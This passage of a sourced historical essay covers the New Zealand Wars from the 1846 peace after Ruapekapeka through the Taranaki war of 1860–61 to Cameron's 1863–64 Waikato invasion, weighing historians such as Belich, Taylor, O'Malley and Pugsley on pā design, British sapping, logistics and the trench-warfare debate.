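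Even if Maning reported the speech accurately, the shelling was the reason given for leaving, and the ambush was what to do next. Wards and Belich could therefore each be partly right. Most of the garrison had probably decided that the pā was no longer worth holding, and the forest was the obvious place to go on fighting. If there was a plan for an ambush, it went wrong. Kawiti was still inside when the troops came in, and his men seem to have rushed back out of the trees towards the British because they feared for his life.

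### The peace of 1846

Despard called the capture a brilliant success. Three days later his force began marching back to the ships. Each man had to carry an unused cannon shot on top of his own weapons and kit, and the column covered about a mile on the first day. Captain Thompson confined a soldier named Whisker for calling the carrying "Bullocks Work". A force with these supply problems could not have occupied the interior for long.

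Nene carried proposals between the two sides. Heke and Kawiti said they would stop fighting if the troops left Ngāpuhi land, and Grey accepted Nene's advice to be lenient. He pardoned both men and confiscated nothing. Taylor writes that Kawiti surrendered on board the steamer *Driver*, but Tipene says Kawiti told Grey that if the governor had had enough, so had he, and if not, he was ready to go on.

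Grey had good reason to settle, because he expected trouble around Wellington and sent 600 troops there in February. The Crown kept the Bay of Islands port and its claim to govern the north, and Ngāpuhi did not join the wars of the 1860s. Heke and Kawiti kept their freedom, their standing and their land, some of which FitzRoy had demanded. They also kept the flagstaff on Maiki Hill down. Kawiti's son arranged for a new one in 1858, after both men had died.

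Belich calls this outcome a paper victory for the British because they occupied an abandoned fort, failed to destroy either leader's forces and then reported a triumph. Wright disagrees. Taylor accepts that the modern pā could beat a British attack in the right circumstances, but he thinks Māori could not have kept up a war of this kind, because each new fort took months of work from people who also had to grow their own food. The British, by contrast, could return with more guns after losing a battle.

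Grey's 1851 letter to London supports both sides. In it he assured London that Māori no longer built pā because the troops could now "readily destroy" them, but admitted that the army had "never yet succeeded in bringing them to a decisive encounter". Heke and Kawiti lost the siege, but Belich has the stronger argument on the terms of the peace, since Grey obtained none of the land that his predecessor had kept fighting for. The Department of Conservation's survey of the wars concludes that the campaign gave Māori throughout the country confidence that they could match Pākehā in war.

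The harm from the fighting continued after the peace. The Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty, found that the Crown refused chances to talk before and during the war, attacked pā and villages, paid too little attention to non-combatants and made the surrender of land a condition of peace. *Tribunal releases report on Te Paparahi o Te Raki inquiry* says that these actions had severe short- and long-term effects on Ngāpuhi. Grey dropped the demand for land. Heke and Kawiti later put their own losses at about 60 killed in the whole war.

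### Did Māori invent trench warfare?

Belich's 1986 book compared the trenches and bunkers of the modern pā with those of the First World War, and argued that some garrisons survived shelling of similar intensity. His 1998 television series went further and suggested that Heke and Kawiti had "invented" modern trench warfare. According to Hill (2013), in *The First Taranaki War*, Tom Gibson had already written in 1974 that Māori dug fire trenches before the American Civil War.

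Military historians objected strongly. G. J. Clayton responded to the book in the *New Zealand Army Journal* in 1987, asking in his title whether Māori engineers were the "Leif Erikssons of trench warfare", after the Norse explorer who reached America long before Columbus. Taylor cites him among the critics who accused Belich of leaving out facts that did not suit his case. Christopher Pugsley replied to the television series in the *New Zealand Defence Quarterly* under the title "Maori Did Not Invent Trench Warfare", and John Gates added further criticism in 2001. Hill reports that military historians have dismissed the claim without exception. Hilliard, who is not a military historian, thought the critics had a point, but regretted that an argument about bunkers had drawn attention away from what Pākehā gained from the wars.

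Trenches were in use long before 1845. The French engineer Vauban dug long trenches parallel to the walls of Maastricht in 1673 and joined them with zigzag saps so that his infantry could approach under cover, and European armies followed his method for the next two centuries. European fortresses also had shellproof rooms, and European engineers used traverses for the same purpose as Kawiti did.

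Belich's case is stronger on how Kawiti combined these elements. In a European siege, attackers did most of the digging while the garrison relied on permanent walls that had taken years to build. In four months, without professional engineers, Kawiti's people built a fort where the whole garrison could wait out a bombardment underground and then man a firing trench in time to meet the infantry. They were also prepared to give it up afterwards. But Burmese troops had done something similar against the British near Rangoon in 1824. They dug trenches as a row of two-man holes hollowed out for shelter, so that a shell could kill no more than two men. Ruapekapeka also differed from the Western Front in its layout. It was a single fenced enclosure, and the Department of Conservation found that Māori did not dig rifle pits in front of a pā, or away from one, until 1860.

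Māori probably worked the design out for themselves. They had been altering their forts step by step since the Musket Wars. Some Māori had travelled to England or lived alongside European sailors and traders, so they could have heard about European earthworks, but there is no evidence that anyone taught them to build these.

The claim that the pā influenced European warfare has the least support. Engineering New Zealand writes that the British used what they had learned from Ruapekapeka "in the Crimea in 1853", and that it led to the trenches of the First World War. RNZ repeated much the same story in January 2026. The British certainly had the information, since Parliament received the plans and Balneavis made a model of the pā that was shown at the Great Exhibition in London in 1851. But neither Engineering New Zealand nor RNZ names an officer who used any of it.

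Britain entered the Crimean War in 1854, and its army then spent most of a year besieging Sevastopol with trenches of the kind Vauban had used. The Russians held improvised earthworks there under heavy bombardment, but they had no reason to have studied a New Zealand fort. The armies of 1914 dug in because of machine guns, magazine rifles and fast-firing artillery, after trench fighting in the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown what such weapons could do. Even the British Army in New Zealand does not seem to have learned from Ruapekapeka, since its commanders sent infantry against Māori trenches again in 1860 and 1864, with heavy losses.

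## Puketakauere and the British sap in Taranaki, 1860–61

The next major war began over a block of land at the mouth of the Waitara River in Taranaki. Te Teira, a rangatira of Te Āti Awa, offered to sell it to Governor Thomas Gore Browne in 1859. Wiremu Kīngi Te Rangitāke, the senior rangatira at Waitara, refused to allow the sale. Gore Browne decided that Teira and his relatives could sell what they had a claim to, and that Kīngi had no right to stop them. Kīngi's people, many of whom lived there, held that the land could not pass to the Crown while the wider community objected. On 5 March 1860 British troops occupied the land, which officials called the Pekapeka Block. According to the Department of Conservation, the troops destroyed the settlements of Kīngi's supporters and left only the pā of Teira and his ally Ihaia.

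The government saw more at stake than a land title. *The War in New Zealand*, a lecture by Captain Pasley of the Royal Engineers, who was wounded in the fighting, quotes an official memorandum of April 1860. The memorandum argued that Taranaki Māori would never have taken up arms without hope of help from the Kīngitanga, which opposed all further land sales to the Crown. Kīngi hardly needed Waikato's encouragement to defend his home, but Kīngitanga fighters did come to his aid.

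### Practice in the Puketapu feud

Taranaki Māori had recently been fighting each other over land sales. In August 1854 Rawiri Waiaua, of the Puketapu hapū, took 26 people to cut the boundary of land he meant to sell. An armed party under Katatore, who opposed the sale, shot 16 of them, and Rawiri died of his wounds. The feud lasted about four years. In 1856 the missionary John Whiteley listed nineteen pā on and around the road north of New Plymouth and wrote that each little settlement had become a fortress.

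One of them was Te Ōropuriri, at Bell Block. Archaeologists began work there in 2002, ahead of a new road, and thought they were digging up a large house. A bigger team returned in 2004 and uncovered a network of trenches. Puke Ariki describes the site as the first gunfighter pā excavated in New Zealand. Archaeologists rarely excavate such sites, because places where people died in battle are tapu (sacred and restricted). They found few bullets at Te Ōropuriri, so probably nobody fought over it.

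The excavation showed how quickly the builders changed their methods. They first built single lines of stockade, then a double stockade with projecting corners, backed by a traversed rifle trench and another fence. The archaeologist Simon Holdaway was "almost certain" that one long pit was a bunker. A bunker would be a little surprising, since no one used artillery in the feud. The builders may have copied a design that had worked in the north, or expected to face British guns.

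Spills of melted lead showed that people had cast musket balls on the site, and a storage pit held twenty empty powder flasks. There was also a piece of slate with a drawing of a cloaked man looking down the barrel of a musket. The house stood on top of these remains, and clay pipes from its hearths, made in 1861 or 1862, date it to after the feud.

### Forts to fight from and leave

Kīngi's side built Te Kohia, a narrow L-shaped pā on a corner of the disputed block, in one night, whereas Ruapekapeka had taken months. Te Kohia was about 33 metres long, with covered rifle trenches behind a double stockade. British troops attacked it the next afternoon, 17 March 1860, in the first engagement of the war. The garrison left that night, and the troops destroyed the empty fort.

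Māori built about thirty pā in the twelve months of the war. Lieutenant-Colonel Robert Carey, a senior British staff officer, thought the pā were valuable because they were hard to reach. He wrote that Māori kept the war away from their homes and crops, shot the attackers as they approached, and left before the fighting came to close quarters.

This depended on the British attacking. *British Logistics in the New Zealand Wars* (Taylor, 2004) describes how Māori provoked them by ambushing settlers and work parties and burning farms. They destroyed 187 farmhouses, some within rifle shot of British stockades.

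The builders of the pā at Kaipopo, south-west of New Plymouth, went too far in saving labour. About 330 people from Taranaki and Ngāti Ruanui built it in two days on a hill above the farms at Waireka. It had no stockade. They dug trenches and rifle pits, roofed them with timber and soil, and surrounded them with a low fence of posts and rails from settlers' farms, tied with flax and wire. The pits faced New Plymouth, and the back of the pā was open.

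On 28 March two columns marched out to bring in settlers from the district. Māori skirmishers engaged the militia and volunteers near the beach, while the regular troops fired from long range and then withdrew to town. Late in the day sailors from the warship *Niger* rushed the hill and took the pā.

Cowan put the Māori dead at fifty. The Department of Conservation gives more than 16, and Belich thinks there were few people there to kill. Taylor supports Belich's view that the fight was small. The militia had only 18 rounds each and the volunteers 30, yet they held out for about three hours and lost two men, so they cannot have had many targets. Most of the garrison was probably down on the slopes when the sailors arrived. Those who remained had no fences like the ones at Ōhaeawai, which were strong enough to hold attackers in front of the defenders' guns.

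### Puketakauere, 27 June 1860

In June the Te Āti Awa war leader Hapurona began strengthening two old pā sites within view of the main British camp at Waitara. They stood about 180 metres apart on a ridge. Onukukaitara, the larger, was a mound with a flagstaff, enclosed partly by a single stockade and partly by a double one. Puketakauere was a smaller platform behind a double ditch, about six metres deep in one part. Gullies ran down both sides of the ridge and met below it in a swamp. Alexander (1863), a British regimental colonel who saw the site later, compared the ground in *Incidents of The Maori War* to a letter Y with the forts in the fork.

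The main defence was outside the stockades. Hapurona's men had dug rifle pits in the fern in front of Onukukaitara, a new practice that year, and others waited in the gullies. NZHistory's *Puketakauere* puts no more than 200 men in the pā and another 150 outside. Another NZHistory page gives a total of at most 400, with about 140 Ngāti Maniapoto, a Kīngitanga tribe, in the pā itself. British estimates at the time were as high as 800.

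Gore Browne had twice told Colonel Emelius Gold, the commander in Taranaki, to suspend operations until he had more men and knew what the Waikato tribes would do. But on 25 June a Māori party came within about 450 metres of the camp to collect timber. Major Thomas Nelson, who commanded there, sent fifty soldiers to investigate, and they walked into an ambush. Alexander says this convinced Nelson to attack. Hapurona may or may not have meant to provoke him.

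Nelson had about 350 men and two howitzers, and he divided them into three columns:

- Captain Bowdler, with 60 men, was to block any escape towards the camp and then join the main attack.
- Captain Messenger, with 125 men, was to circle round by the river, seize the Puketakauere mound, and cut off both retreat and reinforcement.
- Nelson himself was to lead the rest against Onukukaitara. Alexander gives this column 263 men, which must be a mistake, since his own total of 347 leaves only 162.

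Nobody had scouted the ground on the far side of the ridge. The columns left at five in the morning, and at seven the howitzers opened fire on the larger pā from about 365 metres, but they did not make a gap big enough for an assault. Soldiers and sailors spread out to the right and moved towards the edge of a gully, where Māori hidden behind a bank and high fern fired at them from close range. Many soldiers of the 40th Regiment, in action for the first time, thought it unmanly to kneel. Then a large party of Māori reinforcements came down the eastern gully from the direction of Kīngi's settlement and got round the side of the British line.

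Messenger could not help. His men, in greatcoats, were up to their knees in swamp and up to their chins in fern, and the column broke up as it advanced. When he got near the Puketakauere mound, he found it full of defenders. Nelson saw no diversion from the rear and ordered a retreat. The howitzers stopped the Māori from following, but the British left many of their dead and wounded on the field.

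Gold had agreed to march from New Plymouth in support if he knew when the attack would take place. An artillery sergeant had two rockets for the signal, but in the rush he forgot to fire them and pushed them into the fern. When Gold heard about the firing, he got up from his sickbed and marched as far as the flooded Waiongona River. The firing had stopped by then, and he turned back.

The British had 30 men killed and 34 wounded, almost one in five of their force, though NZHistory's *Puketakauere (1860)* counts 32 dead. British accounts claimed that 130 to 150 Māori died. Belich showed that the number was about five, and Taylor, who often disagrees with him, accepts that figure.

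Nelson had planned to attack two stockades and aimed his guns at them, but most of the fire that hit his men came from pits elsewhere. The pits had no fence for gunners to batter, and the high fern left little to aim at. Gullies let the men in the pits reach each other or leave. The pits took very little digging compared with Ruapekapeka. Hapurona's people had left the forts by 25 August, and the British took away forty cartloads of the forts' palisading.

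Belich argues that the defeat changed the course of the war. Taylor answers that the British were already on the defensive, with too few carts, a town full of refugees and not enough food, and would have remained so even if Nelson had won. That is a fair point about the army's ability to advance, but the Department of Conservation links the defeat directly to the decision in early July to enclose New Plymouth with a continuous line of trench and palisade. Nine blockhouses stood outside the line. Crowding and poor food helped disease spread in the town, and it killed 121 settlers during the war, ten times the normal rate.

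### Mahoetahi, 6 November 1860

Māori could not repeat their success at Puketakauere everywhere. In November Wetini Taiporutu arrived in Taranaki with about 80 Ngāti Hauā men and about 60 from other Waikato tribes. They occupied Mahoetahi, an old pā on a low hill beside the road between New Plymouth and Waitara, and began to rebuild it.

Major-General Thomas Pratt, who had replaced Gold in August, sent columns from both places to meet at the hill that morning. Wikiwand's *Battle of Mahoetahi*, a weak source copied from Wikipedia, says his men saw no new palisades or earthworks as they approached. The troops stormed the hill and chased the defenders off. Taylor, following Cowan, puts the defenders' losses at 50 killed and 60 wounded. Graves at the site and in New Plymouth hold 35 of the dead.

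Wetini's men were brave enough for this kind of fighting, but they had just arrived, their works were unfinished, and they had chosen a hill that the British could easily reach from two sides. Pratt surrounded them from a road, whereas Nelson had tried to surround a prepared position across a swamp.

### Eight redoubts and a sap

Pratt had decided soon after he arrived that he would not storm pā with infantry. He gave up outlying posts, brought in horses and bullocks from Auckland and Australia, and set sailors to making equipment for saps, some of it from the Puketakauere palisading. In October he tried sapping on the Kaihihi River, south of New Plymouth. His guns could not break the fence of the first of three pā there, so his men dug towards it. The garrison left as the British prepared to blow a gap in the fence, and the other two pā fell with little resistance.

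The method was slow but simple. At the head of the trench, soldiers dug behind a sap roller, a large bundle of sticks or cane that gave them cover. As they advanced, they protected the trench with gabions, wicker baskets filled with earth, along one side in a single sap and both sides in a double sap. The diggers also left traverses in the trench, as Māori did inside a pā. Redoubts along the way held troops and guns to protect the diggers and cover the next stage.

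On 29 December Pratt marched 900 men and four guns inland from Waitara to Kairau and dug the first redoubt under fire. His troops fired 70,000 rifle rounds that day, Taylor reports, perhaps ten times as many as at Puketakauere. The defenders of Matarikoriko, a nearby hilltop pā with lines of rifle trenches below it, left on the night of 30 December. The Department of Conservation gives most of the figures for the works that followed:

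| Redoubt | Built | Position | Garrison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (Kairau) | 29 December 1860 | Start of the line | 480 |
| No. 2 | 14 January 1861 | 520 m beyond No. 1 | about 150 |
| No. 3 | 18–22 January | 365 m beyond No. 2 | 300 |
| No. 4 | 27–28 January | 283 m beyond No. 3 | 50 |
| No. 5 | 30–31 January | 485 m beyond No. 3 | 100 |
| No. 6 (Huirangi) | 2–5 February | about 700 m beyond No. 3 | 432 |
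| No. 7 | from 10 February | 1,200 m beyond No. 6 | large |
| No. 8 | 28 February | 413 m beyond No. 7 | 50 |

The sap began at No. 3 Redoubt on 22 January and headed for Huirangi, where Māori had dug rifle pits along some 1.5 kilometres of forest edge. This was a barrier pā, a line across the army's route that Pratt could not easily march round. At dawn on 23 January about 140 men of Waikato and Te Āti Awa attacked the redoubt. The garrison drove them off and killed about fifty. It was one of only three Māori assaults on British or colonial redoubts in the wars. Pratt's slow digging had drawn Māori into charging a defended ditch and bank, the mistake that pā builders usually hoped the British would make.

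The sap reached the Huirangi line on 2 February, after about 780 metres, and the defenders moved back to Te Ārei. This pā stood on high ground between a cliff above the Waitara River and a steep gully. On 10 February the British marched about a thousand men forward until they came under fire from the pā, and dug No. 7 Redoubt there. The next sap, begun on 16 February, had covered about 700 metres when the fighting stopped in March. The two saps together were nearly 1.5 kilometres long.

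Judging by the dates and measured lengths, the troops dug roughly 70 metres a day towards Huirangi and 23 towards Te Ārei. Taylor's average of 50 metres a day fits these figures only if it includes the march of 10 February.

### Ridicule and defence

Settlers ridiculed the sap. They had wanted a decisive battle from the start of the war, and one of them had written that Gold deserved nothing but contempt for spending heavily to destroy empty pā and some wheat. They thought Pratt was doing the same thing more slowly. A newspaper report in February called the amount of ammunition used "astounding" and described soldiers firing all day without aiming.

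The effort was large for the ground gained. Pratt had about 3,000 imperial troops in Taranaki, against a Māori force that never exceeded about 1,000 at one time. Even in these last months, only around half of his men were available for field operations. Forty bullock carts constantly carried food, ammunition, gabions and barrels of water to a field force of a thousand. In eleven weeks the British had advanced about three and a half kilometres from Kairau, and Māori still held Te Ārei.

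Taylor thinks the critics judged the sap by the wrong measure. In his view, Pratt was using the army's ability to stay in the field against people who had to go home to plant and gather food. Carey and Alexander had made the same argument in 1863, adding that digging saved soldiers' lives. Pratt did get his men close to two strong lines without ordering a charge across open ground.

The argument about food is sound in principle, but the timing was worse than Pratt had hoped. He chose sapping in August but was not ready until the end of December, after the spring planting. By Taylor's own account, potatoes and wheat ripened in February and March, so the sap could disrupt only the harvest. Māori also eased the burden by taking turns, with some 2,000 to 2,500 fighting at some point, more than twice the number in the field at any one time.

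The British added to the strain with the new Armstrong gun and by firing shells at night. One chief said afterwards that his side used to stop at six o'clock to cook and sleep, but now the shells came down in the dark and "we get no peace". The shelling and digging wore down the defenders of Te Ārei without forcing them out. I think Pratt had found a way to attack a pā without losing a battle, but had not yet shown that he could win a war with it.

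### The truce

Wiremu Tāmihana, the Ngāti Hauā rangatira who had done most to set up the Kīngitanga, came to Taranaki to make peace. Leask's *Atlas of the New Zealand Wars* dates Tāmihana's first ceasefire to 12–15 March 1861 and the last shots to 18 March. Other sources put the final truce on 17 or 19 March.

The British abandoned their remaining redoubts on the line in April and kept only one post on the disputed land, a blockhouse by the river. In May they handed the stockade they had built at Matarikoriko to Hapurona, who was still living in it two years later. Governor Grey, who returned to New Zealand in 1861, gave up the Waitara purchase in May 1863, but fighting had already resumed. The Crown later confiscated land across the district.

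Māori came out of the war with a kind of defence that took less labour to build. Rifle pits in fern or along a forest edge were quick to dig and hard to hit, and men could abandon them overnight. The fighting at Mahoetahi had shown that defenders needed time to prepare such works and a safe way out of them. The attack on No. 3 Redoubt had shown that Māori could do no better than the British against a prepared earthwork. They still could not stop an army that stayed supplied and kept digging. Carey, who had helped Pratt plan the sap, stayed on to serve the next British commander, Lieutenant-General Duncan Cameron, who arrived in March 1861 and was soon looking at routes into the Waikato.

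## The invasion of the Waikato, 1863–64

The Kīngitanga, whose fighters had helped Wiremu Kīngi at Waitara, also grew out of land sales. In the 1850s chiefs across the central North Island watched the Crown buy Māori land block by block, often from sellers whose relatives objected. In 1858 a group of tribes made Te Wherowhero of Waikato their King and put their land under his authority, so that nobody could sell it piecemeal. He died in 1860, and his son Tāwhiao succeeded him. The Kīngitanga's capital was Ngāruawāhia, where the Waikato and Waipā rivers meet. The archaeologist Nigel Prickett's *The Future of New Zealand War Sites and Landscapes* names the Tainui tribes as the King's main supporters and the source of the fighters who went to help tribes elsewhere.

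The King's territory began at the Mangatāwhiri Stream, about 60 kilometres south of Auckland, which was then the capital. Many settlers saw a rival government and plenty of good farmland there. Taylor found that Auckland's provincial superintendent was already urging the occupation of the Waikato in 1855, three years before there was a King. Governor Gore Browne proposed an invasion early in 1861, but military and political objections stopped him.

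Grey returned as governor that September. He offered the Waikato tribes European-style courts and officials, and tried to draw them away from the King. Meanwhile, his troops built a road towards their border, which the army would use to invade if the offer failed to open the Waikato.

Grey justified the invasion by saying that Waikato Māori were about to attack Auckland. Te Ao Māori News' *We used to live in the castle* (2024), which gives the Waikato-Tainui side, disputes this. Rewi Maniapoto, the Ngāti Maniapoto leader whom officials accused of planning the attack, was on his way home from a funeral at Taupō when he heard that the war had started. The Waitangi Tribunal, quoted in NZHistory's *Legacy of war*, concluded that the Waikato tribes never had the option of peace and "were forced into a defensive war".

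Taylor thinks Waikato Māori had prepared for at least 18 months and probably did plan to attack Auckland. They planted crops at Pukekawa and Paparata to feed war parties, and built a large base in the bush between Wairoa and Papakura. Just after the war began, a search of the Māngere and Papakura creeks turned up 18 new canoes that could carry about a thousand men in total. But the earliest of these preparations date from late 1861, and Cameron had already sent an engineer officer to look for invasion routes in April that year. By May he had a list of four. The preparations therefore cannot explain why the Crown began planning an invasion, though they may show what the Kīngitanga would have done if war came.

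Pugsley (2026) has little patience for criticism of Cameron's generalship, but he too accepts that Grey and Cameron devised the war to break the Kīngitanga and take its land for settlers. In *The Invasion of the Waikato*, a review of Vincent O'Malley's 2024 book of the same name, he calls it a "deliberately manufactured war". His disagreement with O'Malley is about how the two sides fought.

### The road, the river and the bread

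Three of Cameron's four possible routes involved landing troops from the sea. He chose the overland route from Auckland to the Mangatāwhiri, and then south up the Waikato River. Troops began building the road in late December 1861. They laid planks side by side to a width of six and a half metres and covered them with broken stone so that carts could use it in winter. The road cost £40,000 and was finished in March 1863. Queen's Redoubt, which had a depot and a field hospital, stood near its southern end at Pōkeno.

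Soldiers drove the wagons because the Commissariat, the army's supply department, reckoned that a civilian driver cost eight shillings a day and a soldier one, and that an officer could order a soldier into enemy country. The Transport Corps it set up in 1861 had 228 horses and as many bullocks when the war began, and 926 horses five months later.

The government acquired two vessels for use on the Waikato River. It bought a steamer, the *Avon*, and in November 1862 ordered a gunboat, the *Pioneer*, from Sydney. A foundry at Onehunga, near Auckland, fitted both with turrets for Armstrong guns and added iron plating to the *Avon*. The government also had coastal cutters converted into armoured barges that the steamers could tow. The *Avon* reached the Waikato on 25 July 1863 and the *Pioneer* on 3 October. Māori allies under Te Wheoro and Waata Kukutai carried stores by canoe from August.

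The army could get little food on the way, so it brought nearly everything from Auckland or overseas. RNZAOC's *New Zealand's Double-Cased Field Oven of the 1860s*, an article on an army supply history website, gives a soldier's daily ration as one and a quarter pounds of bread, a pound of meat and a quarter of a pint of rum, with a little tea, coffee and sugar. At that rate, 12,000 men ate nearly seven tonnes of bread a day. An Auckland foundry built iron ovens for the army, and by late October 1863 nearly every camp was baking its own bread.

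Private contractors supplied the flour, cattle and fodder. Flour rose to £30 a ton on the open market when the call-up of Auckland's men left the farms short of workers. The army's contractor had agreed to less than £14, and he considered breaking the contract and paying the penalty. He kept to it, but asked for the market rate the next time. The Commissariat then shipped in flour from Tasmania and got the new contract for about £24. Fodder was the hardest to supply. Horses and bullocks had to eat on the march, and the carts that brought their oats and hay needed more animals, which also had to be fed.

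By March 1864 supplies for the army's main base passed through ten stages, which Taylor lists with their approximate distances:

| Stage | Distance | Carried by |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland to Onehunga | 10 km | Army carts |
| Onehunga to Drury | 56 km | Hired boats and a steamer |
| Drury to the Mangatāwhiri | 24 km | Army carts |
| Mangatāwhiri to Meremere | 8 km | Army boats |
| Meremere to Rangiriri | 24 km | Packhorses, bullock drays or boats |
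| Rangiriri to Paitai | 8 km | Army boats |
| Paitai to Rāhui Pōkeka | 24 km | Army boats or Māori canoes |
| Rāhui Pōkeka to Ngāruawāhia | 24 km | Steamers |
| Ngāruawāhia to Te Rore | 64 km | Steamers |
| Te Rore to Te Awamutu | 24 km | Packhorses and bullock drays |

The supply line was about 265 kilometres long. Supplies changed vehicles often because the river fell in summer and the *Pioneer* could work only on the deeper reaches. Men handled some loads sixteen times between Auckland and Ngāruawāhia, and they stole so much rum that the Navy refused to take responsibility for the cargo. Cameron guarded against a break in the line by building depots at short intervals as he advanced. He also opened two other routes into the Waikato, from the Firth of Thames to the east and from Raglan on the west coast.

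### The winter raids

British troops crossed the Mangatāwhiri on 12 July 1863, and five days later drove a Māori advance guard off the Koheroa hills beyond it. That day a war party attacked an army convoy on the Great South Road, well behind the British front. For the next two months small groups came out of the Hunua forest to ambush wagons and farmers. On 7 September between 100 and 200 Māori captured the depot at Camerontown, on the lower Waikato River, and destroyed its grain and tarpaulins. Without the tarpaulins, army stores spoiled for months, because most depots had no sheds.

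Cameron wrote on 30 July that guarding his supply line took so many soldiers that "until I receive reinforcements it is impossible for me to advance". His men cleared the bush beside the road to a depth of 180 metres and fortified farmhouses and churches along it. The army did not move south again until the end of October.

Belich and O'Malley count the delay as a Māori success. Pugsley thinks Cameron had intended it. War in July let Grey keep the regiments already in New Zealand and obtain three more from India. It also meant Auckland's men did their militia service in winter, when this did least harm to business. Cameron also needed the *Pioneer* and the militia that recruiters were raising in Australia. This explains well why anyone would start a war in midwinter. But Cameron complained in his letter because he wanted to advance and could not. Probably he expected a pause and the raids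 made it longer, and they certainly tied up more of his men than he liked.

The raids mostly stopped at the end of September, and Taylor regards this as the turning point of the campaign. Gustavus von Tempsky, an officer of the Forest Rangers, a colonial unit that hunted raiders in the bush, could not understand why Māori had stopped ambushing the British along the rivers. One Māori veteran later explained that the war councils had forbidden it, because killing stragglers did not win wars. There were practical reasons too. The militia from Australia started to arrive in October to guard the road, the armoured steamers were hard targets, and the men gathered behind the barrier pā were not available for raids.

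### Counting the two armies

Totals for the British side range from 10,000 to 18,000, largely because they measure different things. Prickett's survey for the Department of Conservation puts the peak at more than 11,000 British troops in the whole country in early 1864. According to Taylor, Cameron had 3,000 men in the field in July 1863 and 12,000 by late December. *Post-Colonialism and the Reinterpretation of New Zealand's Colonial Narrative* (Piper, 2016) quotes two other figures from earlier historians. Matthew Wright counts over 10,000 regulars at the height of the fighting, plus militia and volunteers, and Belich says the Crown mobilised some 18,000 troops.

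Belich's number is probably a total of everyone who served in the campaign, including colonial troops. The Waikato Militia, who enlisted in return for a share of the conquered land, eventually numbered 4,000. Added to Prickett's 11,000, they make 15,000, and Auckland's own militia, volunteers and cavalry could account for most of the rest of Belich's total. These men all drew on the same supply line, but only a minority of them faced a pā. Before his last advance, in January 1864, Cameron collected food for 3,500 infantry and 130 cavalry.

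Wright puts the Māori force at 3,000 to 4,000 at most, and Belich puts the whole Māori population at no more than 60,000. The fighters were also the farm workers, so they took turns fighting, as they had in Taranaki. The British advance began at spring planting and reached the King's best farmland at harvest. According to the Department of Conservation's survey, the great barrier pā needed more men than the tribes could keep there, and the effort lasted one spring and summer.

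O'Malley describes the Kīngitanga force as untrained civilians without officers, who made decisions in councils that could meet in the middle of a battle. Pugsley thinks this is unfair to the rangatira who led them. They were part-time soldiers but not untrained, since many had won their standing in the Musket Wars and had a lifetime's knowledge of fighting with guns and from trenches.

### Meremere and Rangiriri

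The Kīngitanga planned to block the river and the tracks beside it with barrier pā. The first was Meremere, on rising ground beside the Waikato, with Rangiriri some way behind it. A third group around Pāterangi covered the farmland between the Waipā River and Te Awamutu. Belich thinks Māori built these works one after another as the British advanced. Taylor cites settlers' letters of May 1863 that describe the first two as already complete, with earth-covered rifle pits thought to be shellproof. Pugsley agrees with Taylor that Rangiriri was months old when the invasion began, and notes that its builders had left a way through for ordinary traffic on the track.

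Cameron never assaulted Meremere. On 12 August, according to DigitalNZ's *War in the Waikato*, the *Avon* shelled the pā and then steamed past it to scout the river beyond. On 31 October the steamers towed 600 men past on barges and landed them eight kilometres upstream, where they beat off an attack. Cameron had wanted to trap the garrison but could not find a landing place close enough behind it. With the enemy now on both sides, the garrison left. Its defences were built to stop a march up the river bank, and the armoured boats made them useless in a day by carrying troops past them.

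Rangiriri offered a better chance. The main trench ran across a neck of land between the river and a lake, then called Waikare. MTG Hawke's Bay's *Map, Māori fortifications* describes a plan drawn by Māori in 1863, showing rifle pits around the works and the two gunboats on the river. A small redoubt stuck out north from the middle of the line, towards the British. Pugsley compares its size to a two-bedroom house.

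On 20 November, 860 men were to storm the front while boats landed another 300 behind the pā, with 200 sailors in reserve. The river's current delayed the boats, so the men in front attacked alone and lost heavily. They still broke through on their right, on the low ground by the river. Many defenders had run forward to meet them, so the troops from the boats quickly overran the rear trenches when they finally landed. The people in that part of the pā, including women and children, fled under fire to canoes on the lake or into the swamp.

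By then the central redoubt was cut off from food, water and reinforcements, but the soldiers could not get into it. Late in the day a party of artillerymen and then a party of sailors, armed with swords and revolvers, tried to climb its walls, and the defenders drove both back. Fewer men would have died if Cameron had waited, but he was afraid that the garrison would slip away in the dark, as garrisons had done at Ōhaeawai and many other places. During the night engineers dug at the redoubt's wall to bring it down. At first light the men inside put up a white flag.

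O'Malley and Pugsley disagree about what happened next. Cameron reported that he had completely surrounded the redoubt and that its occupants had surrendered unconditionally. O'Malley calls this totally false. He says most of the garrison got out during the night and the flag was an invitation to talk. Pugsley replies that the mass escape took place across the lake the afternoon before, and that only a few leaders, including Tāmihana and possibly the King, got through the ring of soldiers in the dark. He asks what the 180 or so men who remained could have done except surrender.

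That is a fair answer to the military question, but it doesn't settle what the flag meant. Trapped men may still want to negotiate before they hand over their guns, and a parley would have entitled them to do so. Pugsley also describes the leaders slipping away, so the defenders were not completely surrounded. He has the better case on the escape itself, because the canoes were on the lake and the pā behind the redoubt had already fallen.

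Cameron lost 37 dead and the defenders at least 48, not counting those who died in the lake and the swamp. Duncan Mackenzie of the 40th Regiment remembered that the swamps stank of bodies for days. *The Waikato Wars (1863-64)*, on the open teaching wiki WikiEducator, adds that the garrison gave up 175 guns, and that the prisoners went to a hulk in Auckland harbour and then to Kawau Island. They escaped to the mainland in September 1864, using spades and shovels as paddles, but too late to rejoin the fighting.

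The assault on the redoubt repeated Despard's mistake of 1845, but this time the mistake did not save the pā or stop the army. The British could replace their dead, and steamers kept bringing food. The Kīngitanga had lost many irreplaceable leading men of the lower Waikato. In December Cameron occupied Ngāruawāhia without a fight and turned the King's capital into a depot with a small shipyard and a smithy.

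### Around Pāterangi

Four pā that could support one another now blocked the way to the farmland in the south. Taylor calls them the strongest fortifications Māori ever built. About 2,000 men held them, and packhorses brought their food from Rangiaowhia, a village a few kilometres to the rear with hundreds of acres of wheat, potatoes and orchards. One British veteran thought more lives would have been lost in an assault on Pāterangi than at Rangiriri.

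Cameron's army was close to outrunning its supplies. When he ordered thousands more men to Ngāruawāhia at the start of January, his supply officers seem to have had little warning. They bought 300 horses in Auckland without the usual tenders and borrowed boats from warships. Cameron sent one regiment and part of another over the hills towards Raglan only to eat the food stored there. His troops did not reach Te Rore, on the Waipā, until 28 January.

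On 8 February the *Avon* struck a snag and sank in the Waipā with ten days' supplies. A replacement steamer, the *Koheroa*, ran aground on the way upriver. For almost a week the army lived on the reserve at Ngāruawāhia, which carts and Māori canoes brought forward, until the repaired *Koheroa* arrived on 14 February with food for five days. Both Cameron and the naval commander, Commodore Wiseman, later thought this the most dangerous moment of the campaign. Nobody had fired on the army, but a few more days' delay would have forced it to fall back.

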